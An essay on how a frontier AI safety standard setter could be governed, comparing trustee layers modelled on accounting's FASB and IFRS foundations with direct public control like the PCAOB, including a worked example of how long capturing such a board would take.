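# Governance of AI safety standard setters: independence, trustees and accountability

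## What a standard setter does and who can control it

A safety standard is a written statement of what counts as safe enough. Food standards limit the contaminants that a product may contain, and aviation standards prescribe the tests that an aircraft must pass. There is no generally accepted equivalent for the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists such a standard among the requirements for governing these models. He means "a detailed and mutually agreed upon articulation" of what is safe enough. This is looser than a technical standard, which is a formal document that a standards organisation issues and often keeps behind a paywall.

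A standard setter is the body that decides what goes into a standard, and frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models. In 2026, developers, officials and scholars proposed several designs for a frontier AI standard setter. They disagreed about who should appoint the people who write the standards, who should pay them and who should be able to overrule them.

### Audits without an agreed standard

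Every major developer now publishes a safety framework, a document that names the model capabilities that would stop a launch. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish theirs and to report serious incidents within 15 days, as the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing each to an external check of its safety controls. On 10 November the Australian government announced a law that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, as the law firm Piper Alderman reported in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

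Gadinis asks of the inspectors, "what are they inspecting against?" The frameworks are the developers' own, and he thinks they lack a written standard with requirements that all developers must meet. The accord's timetable supports his point, since the auditor is due a month before the standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, because the signatories did not settle who may audit or how independent an auditor must be. Her firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules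 for them, but The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* also notes that the signatories set no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

### Four jobs that proposals tend to merge

Writing a standard means deciding what a developer must do. Brundage gives the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU's AI Act called for, as an example of an effort to write standards.

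Testing, or auditing, means checking whether a developer did what the standard requires. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does work of this kind. Gadinis reports that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) and published the result.

Enforcement penalizes failure to meet a standard. Australia's planned regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties", but the government has not yet published a bill or said which companies and models it would cover.

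Overseeing a standard setter means having power over the body itself. According to Gadinis, the US Treasury wants a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and wants that body to report to a Treasury official, who would be its overseer. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body, financed by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members.

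The GPT-5.5 case shows why it helps to keep these jobs separate. The institute's testers could establish that the jailbreak existed, but more testing would not settle whether a jailbreak of that kind should delay a launch or what penalty OpenAI should face for launching anyway. The first question is for whoever writes the standard, and the second is for an enforcer.

Brundage's scheme has three parts: standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers do. As incentives, he would like federal fines, but also lower insurance premiums and favourable purchasing rules for developers who meet a higher bar. The scheme has no separate part for overseeing whoever writes the standards. Brundage comes closest when he says that several independent sources of demand for standards would help to avoid capture, in which a standard setter's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of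 those it regulates.

A single organisation can hold all four jobs. According to Gadinis, a committee of senior executives at Microsoft writes the company's Responsible AI Standard, an Office of Responsible AI enforces it, a review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and a board committee oversees all three. The review once led Microsoft to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras, so the arrangement has had some effect. But all of this is internal to Microsoft, and Gadinis complains that in company governance generally, nobody independent checks that the process happened.

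Merging some of the jobs in an outside body may be less of a problem. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes the standards for their audits, inspects the firms and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees the board. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes this structure as a possible model for AI. Inspectors who see audits go wrong can tell their colleagues which standard to rewrite, but a body that wrote a poor standard also decides how much the poor results matter.

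The United States also separates two kinds of rules that people in AI tend to call by one name. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, writes rules for what companies report, and the PCAOB writes rules for how auditors check those reports. In the AI debate, Gadinis mainly asks for rules for developers, and Desai for rules for auditors.

David Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, also start from auditing, and they want a standing board to develop and update audit methods. They think a fixed set of audit standards would do active harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply while the technology moved on. Their example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then to a version that could take in images, and then to one with an image generator. They argue that an audit standard suited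 to the original product would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. If they are right, control of the board matters more than the wording of its first standard, because the board will have to keep deciding what the standards should be.

### Independence from whom, accountability to whom

A standard setter is independent of another party if that party cannot dictate the content of its standards. Calling a standard setter independent is therefore not very informative unless the other party is named. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) calls the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which those three companies plan to set up, an independent body. It may well be independent of government, but whether it is independent of its three founders is a separate question. NTIA also calls the FASB independent, although the SEC oversees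 its budget.

Gadinis worries mainly that the president would control a new AI agency. He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could then dismiss the new agency's head at will, however carefully Congress had drafted its mandate.

No standard setter can be independent of everybody. It needs money, and it usually needs someone with legal or commercial power to get its standards followed. A body that stops taking developers' money may have to ask a legislature for funding, and would then depend on the legislature instead. A standard setter can consult developers, who know things about their models that outsiders don't, and still be independent of them if it makes its own decisions. Capture is harder to spot than direct instruction, because a board can be captured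 without anyone telling it what to decide.

Accountability is an equally vague term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens deliberately uses it in a narrow sense, to mean a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A standard setter can be tested against this definition by asking who must explain what, to which forum, and with what consequences.

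Any of these elements can be missing, including the "what". In an earlier handbook chapter, Bovens (2005) distinguishes information about how an actor performed its tasks, about outcomes and about procedures, and adds that failures in particular often call for a justification. A standard setter could publish every comment letter and vote, and so account fully for its procedure, without ever having to say whether its standard prevented any harm.

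The forum can also be too vague to hold anyone to account. Bovens allows it to be a specific person or agency, the general public, or even God or one's conscience. A standard setter that answers to the public at large has no specific person or body to question it further when its first answer is evasive. Consequences are probably the easiest element to leave out. A public consultation obliges a board to explain its draft and lets anyone object, but it doesn't meet Bovens's test on its own if objectors can do nothing when the board ignores them.

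### Five levers of control

There are five ways to control a standard setter: appointing and removing its members, funding it, setting its agenda, approving or vetoing its standards, and reviewing its procedure.

Whoever appoints a board's members influences what the board will find reasonable. The power to remove members gives more direct control, because a member who could lose the seat over one vote has to consider that risk at every vote. Fixed terms and rules that allow dismissal only for misconduct help protect members, but Gadinis's objection to a federal agency is in effect that such protections no longer hold against the president.

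Funding gives control over a standard setter through its amount, source and conditions. A developer that pays voluntarily can stop paying. An authority that approves the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, can keep it too small for a project to go ahead without mentioning that project.

The agenda determines which standards get written and when. Control over it leaves few traces, because a standard that nobody started has no draft to dispute. In a field that moves as fast as Manheim and colleagues describe, setting the agenda also includes choosing not to update an old standard. A board might write careful rules for publicly released models but never address models that developers use only internally, where Brundage considers demonstrating safety an unsolved problem.

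The most direct way to control a standard setter is to require approval of its standards. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and standards. It has looser control over the FASB, whose standards it recognises as "generally accepted" while keeping the legal authority to set accounting standards itself. Recognition can still lead a standard setter to change substantially. Gadinis recounts that the SEC refused to recognise international accounting standards unless the body that wrote them reformed, and that in 2001 the international board separated from the industry that funded it.

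Reviewing procedure means checking whether the standard setter followed its due process, the published steps a standard must pass through, such as consultation, public meetings, voting and giving reasons. The reviewer is not supposed to judge whether the board reached the right answer. But a reviewer that can order another consultation can delay a standard it dislikes, and where a standard can become obsolete within a year, a long delay has almost the same effect as a veto.

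These levers also supply the consequences in Bovens's test. A forum that can't remove anyone, cut a budget, refuse a standard or send one back can only complain. But a party that holds all five levers can more or less write the standard indirectly. Independence and accountability therefore both depend on who holds these powers, and much of the disagreement over AI is about how to divide them.

One way to divide them is to add a trustee layer, a group that appoints, funds and reviews a standard setter but does not write or approve its standards. The idea comes from the accounting boards. In 2009, public authorities added a monitoring board to oversee the international board's trustees. They gave it a veto over appointments and, according to Gadinis, no other power. The table shows the intended division and where it could fail.

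| Lever | Trustee layer | Where the line could blur |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing members | Normally holds | Dismissing a member over an unpopular vote is control of content |
| Funding | Normally holds | A smaller budget rules out some projects |
| Setting the agenda | Should not hold | Advice on priorities carries weight when it comes from the paymaster |
| Approving or vetoing standards | Should not hold | Repeated procedural objections can have the same effect |
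| Reviewing procedure | Normally holds | A complaint about process can stand in for a complaint about substance |

So the design depends on trustees who have three strong powers but don't use them to influence the content of standards, and who stop funders and politicians from influencing it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would have no common standard setter and would leave each company responsible for the safety of its own products, ETV Bharat reports. Among those who want a common standard setter, some would put trustees between the people who write the standards and anyone who funds or could pressure them. Others would have a single standard setter answer directly to public authority. The rest would give the work to an industry body, either alone or under a supervising agency, meaning a government agency that can approve, reject or order its rules.

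## The case for trustees between the standard setter and its funders

Gadinis wants frontier AI to copy accounting. An independent board would set the rules for developers, and a corps of auditors would verify that each developer had followed them. He thinks developers already have many of the other parts of such a system. Before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures, it consulted more than thirty outside experts, whose advice shaped the release. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month's access to unreleased models at four labs in spring 2026. A standard setter could start from practices like these and decide which to make compulsory.

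This starting point suits developers, which also makes it risky. Gadinis believes that the EU's AI Act copied the firms' own regime "almost intact". A standard setter that did the same would mostly turn current practice into a requirement. Standard setters need enough independence to conclude that current practice is inadequate.

The auditors in his scheme would do roughly what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes. With access to non-public information, they would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up against deception. These levels describe how thorough an audit is but don't define what counts as passing.

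Others had recommended accounting as a model before Gadinis did. PwC, one of the largest audit firms, told NTIA that policymakers should look to financial reporting as "the gold standard". PwC makes money from that system, but NTIA also judged the structure relatively effective, though it acknowledged that the structure has critics.

### How accounting divides the powers

Both accounting models place the trustee layer in a private foundation. In the United States, this is the Financial Accounting Foundation, whose trustees oversee the FASB and a separate board for state and local government accounts. Internationally, it is the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) Foundation, whose trustees oversee the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB writes standards for companies' sustainability disclosures.

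In the American model, the SEC has legal power over accounting standards but no formal veto over the trustees, whereas in the IFRS model the Monitoring Board can veto trustees but has no power over the standards.

The table lists the main rules, which come mostly from the Financial Accounting Foundation's January call for nominations (2026) and the IFRS Foundation's constitution (2021).

| | United States | International |
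|---|---|---|
| Trustees | 14 to 18, single five-year terms | 22, three-year terms, normally renewable once |
| Who appoints them | The sitting trustees, after hearing the SEC's views | The sitting trustees, with the Monitoring Board's approval |
| Standard setter | FASB: seven members, five-year terms, renewable once | IASB and ISSB: normally 14 members each, first terms of up to five years, ten years at most |
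| Who appoints its members | The trustees | The trustees |
| Votes to issue a standard | Simple majority | Nine on a board of 14 |
| What trustees may not touch | Technical standards, or the agenda by way of the budget | Technical matters, or the final decision on the agenda |

### The American foundation

The accounting profession designed the American foundation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, commissioned a study that in March 1972 proposed a foundation "separate from all existing professional bodies". The separation was limited at first. Polley recounts in *From the President's Desk* that the study gave the AICPA's president one of nine trustee seats and let the AICPA's board fill the other eight. The foundation filed for incorporation that June. In 1973 the AICPA and then the SEC recognised the FASB's standards as authoritative.

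The profession and other outside groups gave up their hold on the trustees slowly. In 1977, *Statement of Position on Study Entitled "The Accounting Establishment"*, by the Financial Accounting Foundation and FASB, responded to a Senate staff study, in part on the FASB's independence. *Parent votes to hike independence* describes how eight organisations nominated candidates for their own seats, with each candidate needing approval from a majority of the organisations' heads. In 1996 the SEC's chair, Arthur Levitt, asked for a majority of trustees with strong public-service backgrounds. The trustees added seats for the public and for people who use financial statements, but according to Polley outside organisations kept the right to nominate a majority. The trustees took the final say over all appointments only in 2008, 36 years after the Foundation was set up, and have chosen their own successors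 since.

By then Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Under the Act, the SEC may recognise a private body's accounting standards only if the body has a board of trustees serving the public interest. Most of the trustees must have had no tie to an audit firm for at least two years. The SEC (2003) found that the foundation and the FASB met these conditions. It also said it expected to be told of each planned appointment to either body and to be able to give its views, though the trustees would make the final choice.

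The SEC also kept powers that bypass the trustees. The SEC can direct companies not to follow a FASB standard, write accounting standards itself, or recognise another private body alongside the FASB. It described its refusals of FASB standards as rare. It also said that it doesn't dictate the outcome of projects so long as the conclusions protect investors, which leaves the SEC to decide whether they do. So the American trustees protect the FASB from funders much more than from the SEC.

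On paper, the limits on the trustees are strict. Larson, then a trustee, explains in *What is the role of the FAF?* that the foundation's by-laws prohibit trustees from playing any role in setting technical standards and from using the budget to influence the agenda. He thought the trustees had gone to great lengths to avoid even appearing involved.

The trustees have, however, repeatedly changed the FASB's voting rules. In 1991 they raised the number of votes needed to issue a standard from four to five, according to the FASB. In 2002 they voted unanimously to return to a simple majority of the seven members, a change that the Financial Accounting Foundation (2002) presented as a matter of efficiency. A proposal with four supporters would therefore have passed in 1990, failed in 1992 and passed in 2003, although no trustee ever voted on an accounting standard.

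The trustees went further in 2008. CFO's *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time?* (2008) reports that they let the FASB's chair set the agenda, instead of a majority of the board, so that the board could respond faster. It also reports that they cut the board from seven members to five, a by-law change that needed the votes of 11 of the 13 trustees. The board was back to seven by 2011, and in 2013 the trustees returned the agenda to a majority vote, according to Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013).

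The trustees had strong influence over the agenda. Under the FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011), the chair set the agenda subject to the trustees' oversight and served "at the pleasure" of the trustees. They could therefore dismiss the one person who chose the projects without having to show misconduct. Even if they never used this power as a threat, an AI body that copied those rules would start with a gap in the buffer between it and its funders.

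### The international foundation

The international model also began with the profession. Professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973, and Gadinis calls it a club for its first 25 years. Under pressure from the SEC, the committee agreed to replace itself. In December 1999 it appointed the nominating committee that chose the first trustees, who took office in May 2000. The trustees formed the foundation in February 2001, and the IASB took over the old committee's work that year.

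For some years after that, no outside body approved the trustees. IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation Trustees* describes them as a self-perpetuating board that had to consult outside organisations before filling a seat but made the choice itself. Two seats normally went to senior partners of large accounting firms. Accounting Today's *IFRS Foundation Reduces Size of IASB* notes that the trustees later dropped that requirement. The Monitoring Board ended the self-appointment in 2009.

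The constitution separates IASB members from industry more firmly than it separates the trustees. Full-time members must cut all ties with their employers and may not keep a right to return. Up to three of the 14 members may be part-time and keep other work if they can show they are independent enough. Trustees meet at least twice a year and receive an annual fee. They may include senior people from audit firms and companies that prepare accounts. No one may be a trustee and an IASB member at the same time.

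Trustees decide most matters, including appointments to the boards, by a simple majority of those voting, with a quorum of 60 per cent. That is 14 of the 22 trustees, so at the smallest allowed meeting eight votes could appoint an IASB member. Eight could also dismiss one, but only for "poor performance", misbehaviour, incapacity or breach of contract. Dismissing a trustee takes 75 per cent of all trustees, or 17 votes. Of the grounds for dismissing an IASB member, "poor performance" needs the most scrutiny, because the trustees also set the criteria for judging it.

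Trustees may discuss the boards' agendas but not determine them, and they have no part in technical matters. They do have some control over speed, because 75 per cent of them must agree before the IASB can shorten the minimum period for public comment. Even then, it can't skip the consultation. An AI standard setter that had to respond to a sudden new capability would soon need its trustees' approval under such a rule.

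Trustees can decide whether a foundation issues standards on a subject, even though they don't draft the standards themselves. In 2020 the IFRS Foundation's trustees asked the public whether there was demand for global sustainability reporting standards, and in October 2021 they amended the foundation's constitution to create a second board, the ISSB, to write them. The comparable choice in AI might be whether to create a board for models that developers use only internally.

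The trustees want both boards to be smaller. In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed eight to 12 members for each, to keep the boards within its resources. The trustees expect each board to have ten members from 2028. A standard would need a simple majority plus one, which is seven votes on a board of ten. Comments closed on 16 November 2026.

### What the Monitoring Board can veto

Gadinis writes that in 2009 the Monitoring Board "took a veto over who sits on the board and nothing else". Judging by his preceding sentences, "the board" appears to mean the standard-setting board, and if so he is wrong. The Monitoring Board approves the appointment and reappointment of trustees (section 6 of the constitution). The trustees appoint the members of the IASB and the ISSB without needing the Monitoring Board's approval (section 16).

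The Monitoring Board has a real veto over who becomes a trustee. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Appointment process*, the Monitoring Board approves the appointment procedure each year. The trustees then advertise the vacancies, shortlist and meet candidates, and commission background checks. They send their choices to the Monitoring Board, which interviews the candidates before it decides.

"Nothing else" is closer to the truth but still too strong, because the Monitoring Board also approves the trustees' choice of chair, advises the trustees on their work and receives their annual written report. It can refer an issue to the IASB or the ISSB and ask to meet their chairs to discuss how they propose to resolve it. The Accountant reported that it praised the IASB's progress on new projects, including one on intangible assets, at a 2025 meeting. The authorities can therefore make their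 views on the work known, but Gadinis is right that they can't order or reject a standard, which is probably his main point.

The correction matters to anyone copying the design because, with a veto over members of the standard setter, public authorities could keep out a person whose technical views they disliked. With a veto over trustees, they can only keep out someone who might later appoint such a person.

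A veto is also weaker than a power to appoint. The Monitoring Board may recommend candidates for trustee, but the trustees make the nominations. The board decides by consensus, so any member can block an appointment but cannot force one alone. Its original members were the European Commission, the SEC, Japan's financial regulator and two committees of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. Mondo Visione reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2023. If Gadinis is right that every American agency but the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, the president indirectly holds the SEC's veto.

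Gadinis also calls the FASB "the same design under a different flag". The American and international designs both have trustees with a board beneath them. But no group of public authorities approves the American trustees, and the international Monitoring Board has nothing like the SEC's power to override a standard. Gadinis objects to putting AI standards under a federal official, so the international design fits his argument better than the American one.

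### The argument for a buffer

The Financial Accounting Foundation's *From the President's Desk* argues that trustees insulate the boards from politics and special interests and keep the boards accountable to everyone with a stake in financial reporting. The insulation argument has three premises.

1. The people who fund a standard setter, and the politicians who could override it, will try to influence what it writes.
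2. They will do so mainly through appointments and money.
3. If a separate group controls appointments and money but may not decide content, outsiders lose their means of influence and nobody inside gains it.

Few people in the AI debate dispute that standard setters will face pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no money from AI companies should influence how anyone defines "safe" or "tested". An essay in Lawfare predicts that any federal supervisor of AI will follow the party in power, whichever department houses it. Neither point implies that a trustee layer is needed. The Council on Foreign Relations piece, for example, proposes using neutral, non-industry money to pay for the definitions and industry's money to pay for shared testing tools.

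The premise about channels is less secure. Appointments and money are the steady channels of influence, and they appeal to funders because using them never requires stating a demand. But a legislature can also threaten to overrule a standard by statute, and companies can threaten to ignore it. Trustees have no formal power to stop either threat, though they can protest and keep paying the board's salaries during the dispute.

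The last premise distinguishes trustees from just another committee. An official who appoints a board member and also sits in on the board's decisions can trade the appointment for a favorable decision. A trustee has to choose someone who will vote over five years on dozens of questions, many of which nobody has thought of yet. Appointments are therefore a poor way to win a particular vote, though still a good way to shift the board's general outlook.

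The main objection is that these premises don't ensure that the trustees themselves are independent. If a developer or a president can choose the trustees, the buffer only moves the pressure from the standard setter to them. In Gadinis's own account, OpenAI's non-profit board was meant to check its chief executive but "dissolved on contact with him". "Charters and mission statements do not implement themselves," he writes, and he concludes that an outsider has to inspect the procedure. But a trustee layer is also set up by a charter, so his warning applies to it too.

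Defenders can answer that trustees are easier to protect than an ordinary board, because the power to choose them can be spread widely. The IFRS constitution spreads its trustees across regions and professions, and American law limits the share of auditors. Letting trustees choose their own successors keeps outsiders from influencing appointments, but it also means no outsider can replace the trustees if they come to share a bad outlook. The Monitoring Board was a compromise between outside control and self-selection, though it raises the same question about who should choose its own members.

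Defenders needn't claim that a buffer is impossible to take over. It is enough that a takeover is slow and visible.

### How long a takeover takes

Suppose a body has 15 trustees on three-year terms and replaces five each year. The trustees appoint a seven-member board on staggered five-year terms. The number of board seats that come up each year follows a repeating five-year pattern of one, two, one, two, one. Trustees and board members serve only one term and cannot be dismissed. An outsider, perhaps a president or a group of developers, gains control of every new trustee appointment. Each year the sitting trustees fill the vacant board seats shortly before the new trustees arrive.

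The table shows how many seats the outsider's choices hold at the end of each year. The last column is for a body without trustees, where the outsider appoints the board directly.

| End of year | Trustees (of 15) | Board seats through trustees (of 7) | Board seats appointed directly (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 7 |

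The outsider passes the eight trustees needed for a majority in the second year. Gaining the four board seats needed for a majority takes three more years, because only 1.4 seats a year come up on average. The takeover therefore takes about five years with trustees and about three without. If new trustees took their seats just before the board vacancies came up, the outsider would need about four years instead of five.

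Two extra years can make a large difference. A president who controlled every trustee appointment from the first day of a four-year term would leave office one seat short of a board majority, whereas one who appointed the board directly would have a majority for the final year. With trustees in place, an outsider also has to make ten suspect trustee appointments before filling any board seat, which gives journalists, courts and legislators time to object.

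Controlling only some of the appointments may achieve nothing. An outsider who chooses two of the five new trustees each year has six trustees after three years and never gets more, which is two short of a majority. An outsider who chooses three of the five has nine by then. This is the best argument for spreading nominations among groups that don't act together.

The accounting bodies' own terms of office imply similar or longer delays. If vacancies were spread evenly over time, an outsider who controlled every appointment and refused every renewal would need about five years to get nine votes on the IASB, and nearly six to get majorities on both an American foundation of 16 trustees and a seven-member FASB. If every IFRS trustee instead served six years and every IASB member eight, getting the nine IASB votes would take more than eight years.

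The delay depends on protecting both trustees and board members from dismissal at will. If the outsider could dismiss trustees at will, it could replace eight of them at once, and the delay would fall to the three years provided by the board's own terms, so the trustees would add nothing. If the trustees' terms were protected but they could dismiss board members at will, the outsider would have the whole board after two years. With no trustees and protected board terms, it would take three years, so a badly designed trustee layer can be worse than none. If both trustees and board members could be dismissed at will, the takeover could take just a day.

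Changing the size of the board is another shortcut. Trustees who could enlarge it from seven members to 15 could add eight of their own at once. The IFRS Foundation requires 75 per cent of its trustees to approve amendments to its constitution. Applying that rule to changes in board size would delay the takeover by only one year in the example, because the outsider controls every trustee by the end of the third year. The IFRS trustees want to match each board's size to its workload, and the August 2026 draft would let them choose any size between eight and 12 without an amendment. That range is too narrow to allow packing on its own, but it would speed up a takeover already under way.

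Renewable terms weaken the protection less visibly, because a board member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the new trustee majority before any seat changes hands. The American trustees avoid this problem themselves by serving single five-year terms, which replaced three-year terms in 2008, according to The Accountant. The next FASB chair will also serve a single seven-year term, but other members can still seek reappointment.

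Voting rules change the timing too. If a standard needed five of the seven votes, as at the FASB from 1991 to 2002, the outsider could not issue one until the sixth year. But three seats would be enough to block any standard, and the outsider would have those in the fourth year. A developer that wanted no new rules would prefer the higher threshold.

The delay also protects a bad board. Suppose the original seven members are captured or not up to the job, and reformers win control of every trustee appointment. The reformers would also need five years to get a new majority on the board, or three if the existing trustees agreed with them, since vacancies alone would then be enough. Manheim and colleagues want a board that keeps updating audit standards because AI evolves so rapidly, and even three years is slow for such a field.

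Allowing dismissal for poor performance would speed up the repair, but if the trustees alone judged performance, it would speed up a takeover just as much. A designer could first require a finding of poor performance from another body, or a 75 per cent vote of the trustees. In the example, the vote requirement would stop the outsider only until the third year, when it controls all the trustees. Requiring a finding from another body might work for longer, provided that the outsider doesn't also choose that body.

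When turnover is slow, whoever makes the first appointments gets the most protection. In both accounting models, the profession had a large say in choosing the first trustees. If the three developers behind the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI named its first 15 trustees and first seven board members on the terms used here, and a public body took over all trustee appointments the next day, the board members chosen by the developers would keep their majority for about five years.

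## The case for one standard setter answering directly to public authority

The slow turnover that trustees bring will seem a drawback to anyone who worries more about weak or outdated standards than about hostile takeovers. The accounting design also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when a standard fails. Suppose a developer meets the common standard and releases a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital network. Members of the standard setter could truthfully say that they followed due process, the trustees that their rules forbid them to touch content, and the monitoring board that it only approves trustees. If a government department had written the standard, the minister in charge would have to explain it.

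There is also a democratic argument for direct control. A safety standard for frontier AI sets how much risk the public must bear. Scientists can estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but their expertise doesn't settle how high a chance other people should accept in return for faster medicine or cheaper software. In a democracy, that decision normally belongs to people voters can remove. OpenAI agrees, at least in principle. It wrote in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules (reprinted and annotated in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

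### Many hands and many masters

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning blame the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Trustees and monitoring boards make this harder by adding more people to the process.

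Thompson's remedy supports the case against trustees less than his diagnosis does. He would hold individual officials responsible for what they helped to cause, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He didn't want to blame the organisation as a whole, or automatically blame the person at the top, who may not have known what subordinates were doing. A layered system could partly meet this standard by publishing who appointed each member, how each member voted and who sent a draft back. Even a single agency could fail to meet it if it kept its internal disagreements secret.

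Jonathan Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, starts from the body that has to do the answering. He separates five things that people mean when they call an organisation accountable:

- Transparency: it reveals the facts of its performance.
- Liability: it faces consequences for that performance.
- Controllability: it does what its superior wants.
- Responsibility: it follows the rules.
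- Responsiveness: it meets the demands or needs of the people it serves.

Koppell studied the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that has managed the internet's domain names since 1998. The US Commerce Department expected ICANN to carry out its policy. Internet users expected it to respond to them, and in 2000 they elected five of its directors in an online vote, though ICANN dropped such elections within a few years. Businesses and foreign governments had their own expectations. Koppell concluded that ICANN suffered from "multiple accountabilities disorder", meaning that it tried to be accountable in conflicting senses and satisfied few of the people who wanted it to answer to them.

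A frontier AI board overseen by trustees could end up in the same position. Officials might press for a standard within weeks while the trustees insisted on a full consultation. Developers and safety researchers could each rightly complain that the board was ignoring them, because it couldn't satisfy both.

A minister who is the only overseer can also demand speed, full consultation and no extra cost to developers, but has the authority to choose between these demands when they conflict. A standard setter with several overseers has to guess which one matters most. So Koppell's argument supports a clear order of command more than any particular number of layers.

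### An audit regulator without trustees

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, is probably the best working example of the direct model. Until 2002, the American accounting profession wrote its own audit standards and paid for a Public Oversight Board that oversaw the firms' reviews of one another. Congress created the PCAOB that year, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, to restore investors' trust, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms*.

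The PCAOB has five members and no trustees. The SEC appoints the members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The SEC also approves the budget and the standards, so it holds nearly all the means of control itself. The PCAOB chooses most of its own projects, but the SEC can dismiss its chair.

Only the SEC could dismiss a PCAOB member, and Congress had at first required it to show good cause. The Supreme Court assumed that the president, in turn, could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for cause. A president who thought a PCAOB member was doing badly could therefore neither dismiss the member nor make the SEC do so. A campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund, and a small Nevada audit firm that the PCAOB had inspected and criticised challenged this arrangement. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court struck down the members' protection by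 five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that diffusing power in this way also diffuses accountability, which is close to Thompson's worry.

The Court struck down the members' protection from dismissal and left the rest of the PCAOB intact. The SEC could then dismiss members at will, and it has done so under both parties. In 2021, under a Democratic chair, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke. In July 2025 his successor, Erica Williams, told her staff that she was leaving at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's new Republican chair.

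On 30 January 2026, the SEC named a new chair and three new members to the five-seat PCAOB board in a single announcement, keeping one sitting member (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). In the worked example above, appointing a new majority took about three years, even without trustees, because the members' terms were protected. One of the new PCAOB members, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*).

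Changes to the standards soon followed. In 2024, under Williams, the PCAOB adopted quality-control standards that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality-control systems. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the new board proposed in June 2026 to rescind parts of those standards, including that requirement. The SEC approved amendments to the main quality-control standard on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*), less than nine months after the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office. Logothetis also plans for inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. In August, the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

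People who thought the 2024 standards were needlessly costly will see these quick changes as a repair, while people who valued the standards will see a takeover. The direct model allows either to happen equally quickly. It also made it easy to tell who was responsible, because Atkins asked Williams to leave, and the SEC chose her replacement and approved the amendments.

A standard setter that answers to the government can still have close ties to the industry. Logothetis had spent four decades at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. Such a body can also let its standards go out of date. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted many of the profession's existing audit standards as a temporary measure, and some were still in force two decades later. The SEC had the power to press for replacements throughout that time.

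### Attempts to abolish the board

Some members of Congress would go further and abolish the PCAOB. On 30 April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee approved a proposal to transfer its work to the SEC within a year, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The proposal became part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214. In June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the proposal broke the Byrd Rule. That rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of bills that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The PCAOB therefore survived without a Senate vote on whether to keep it.

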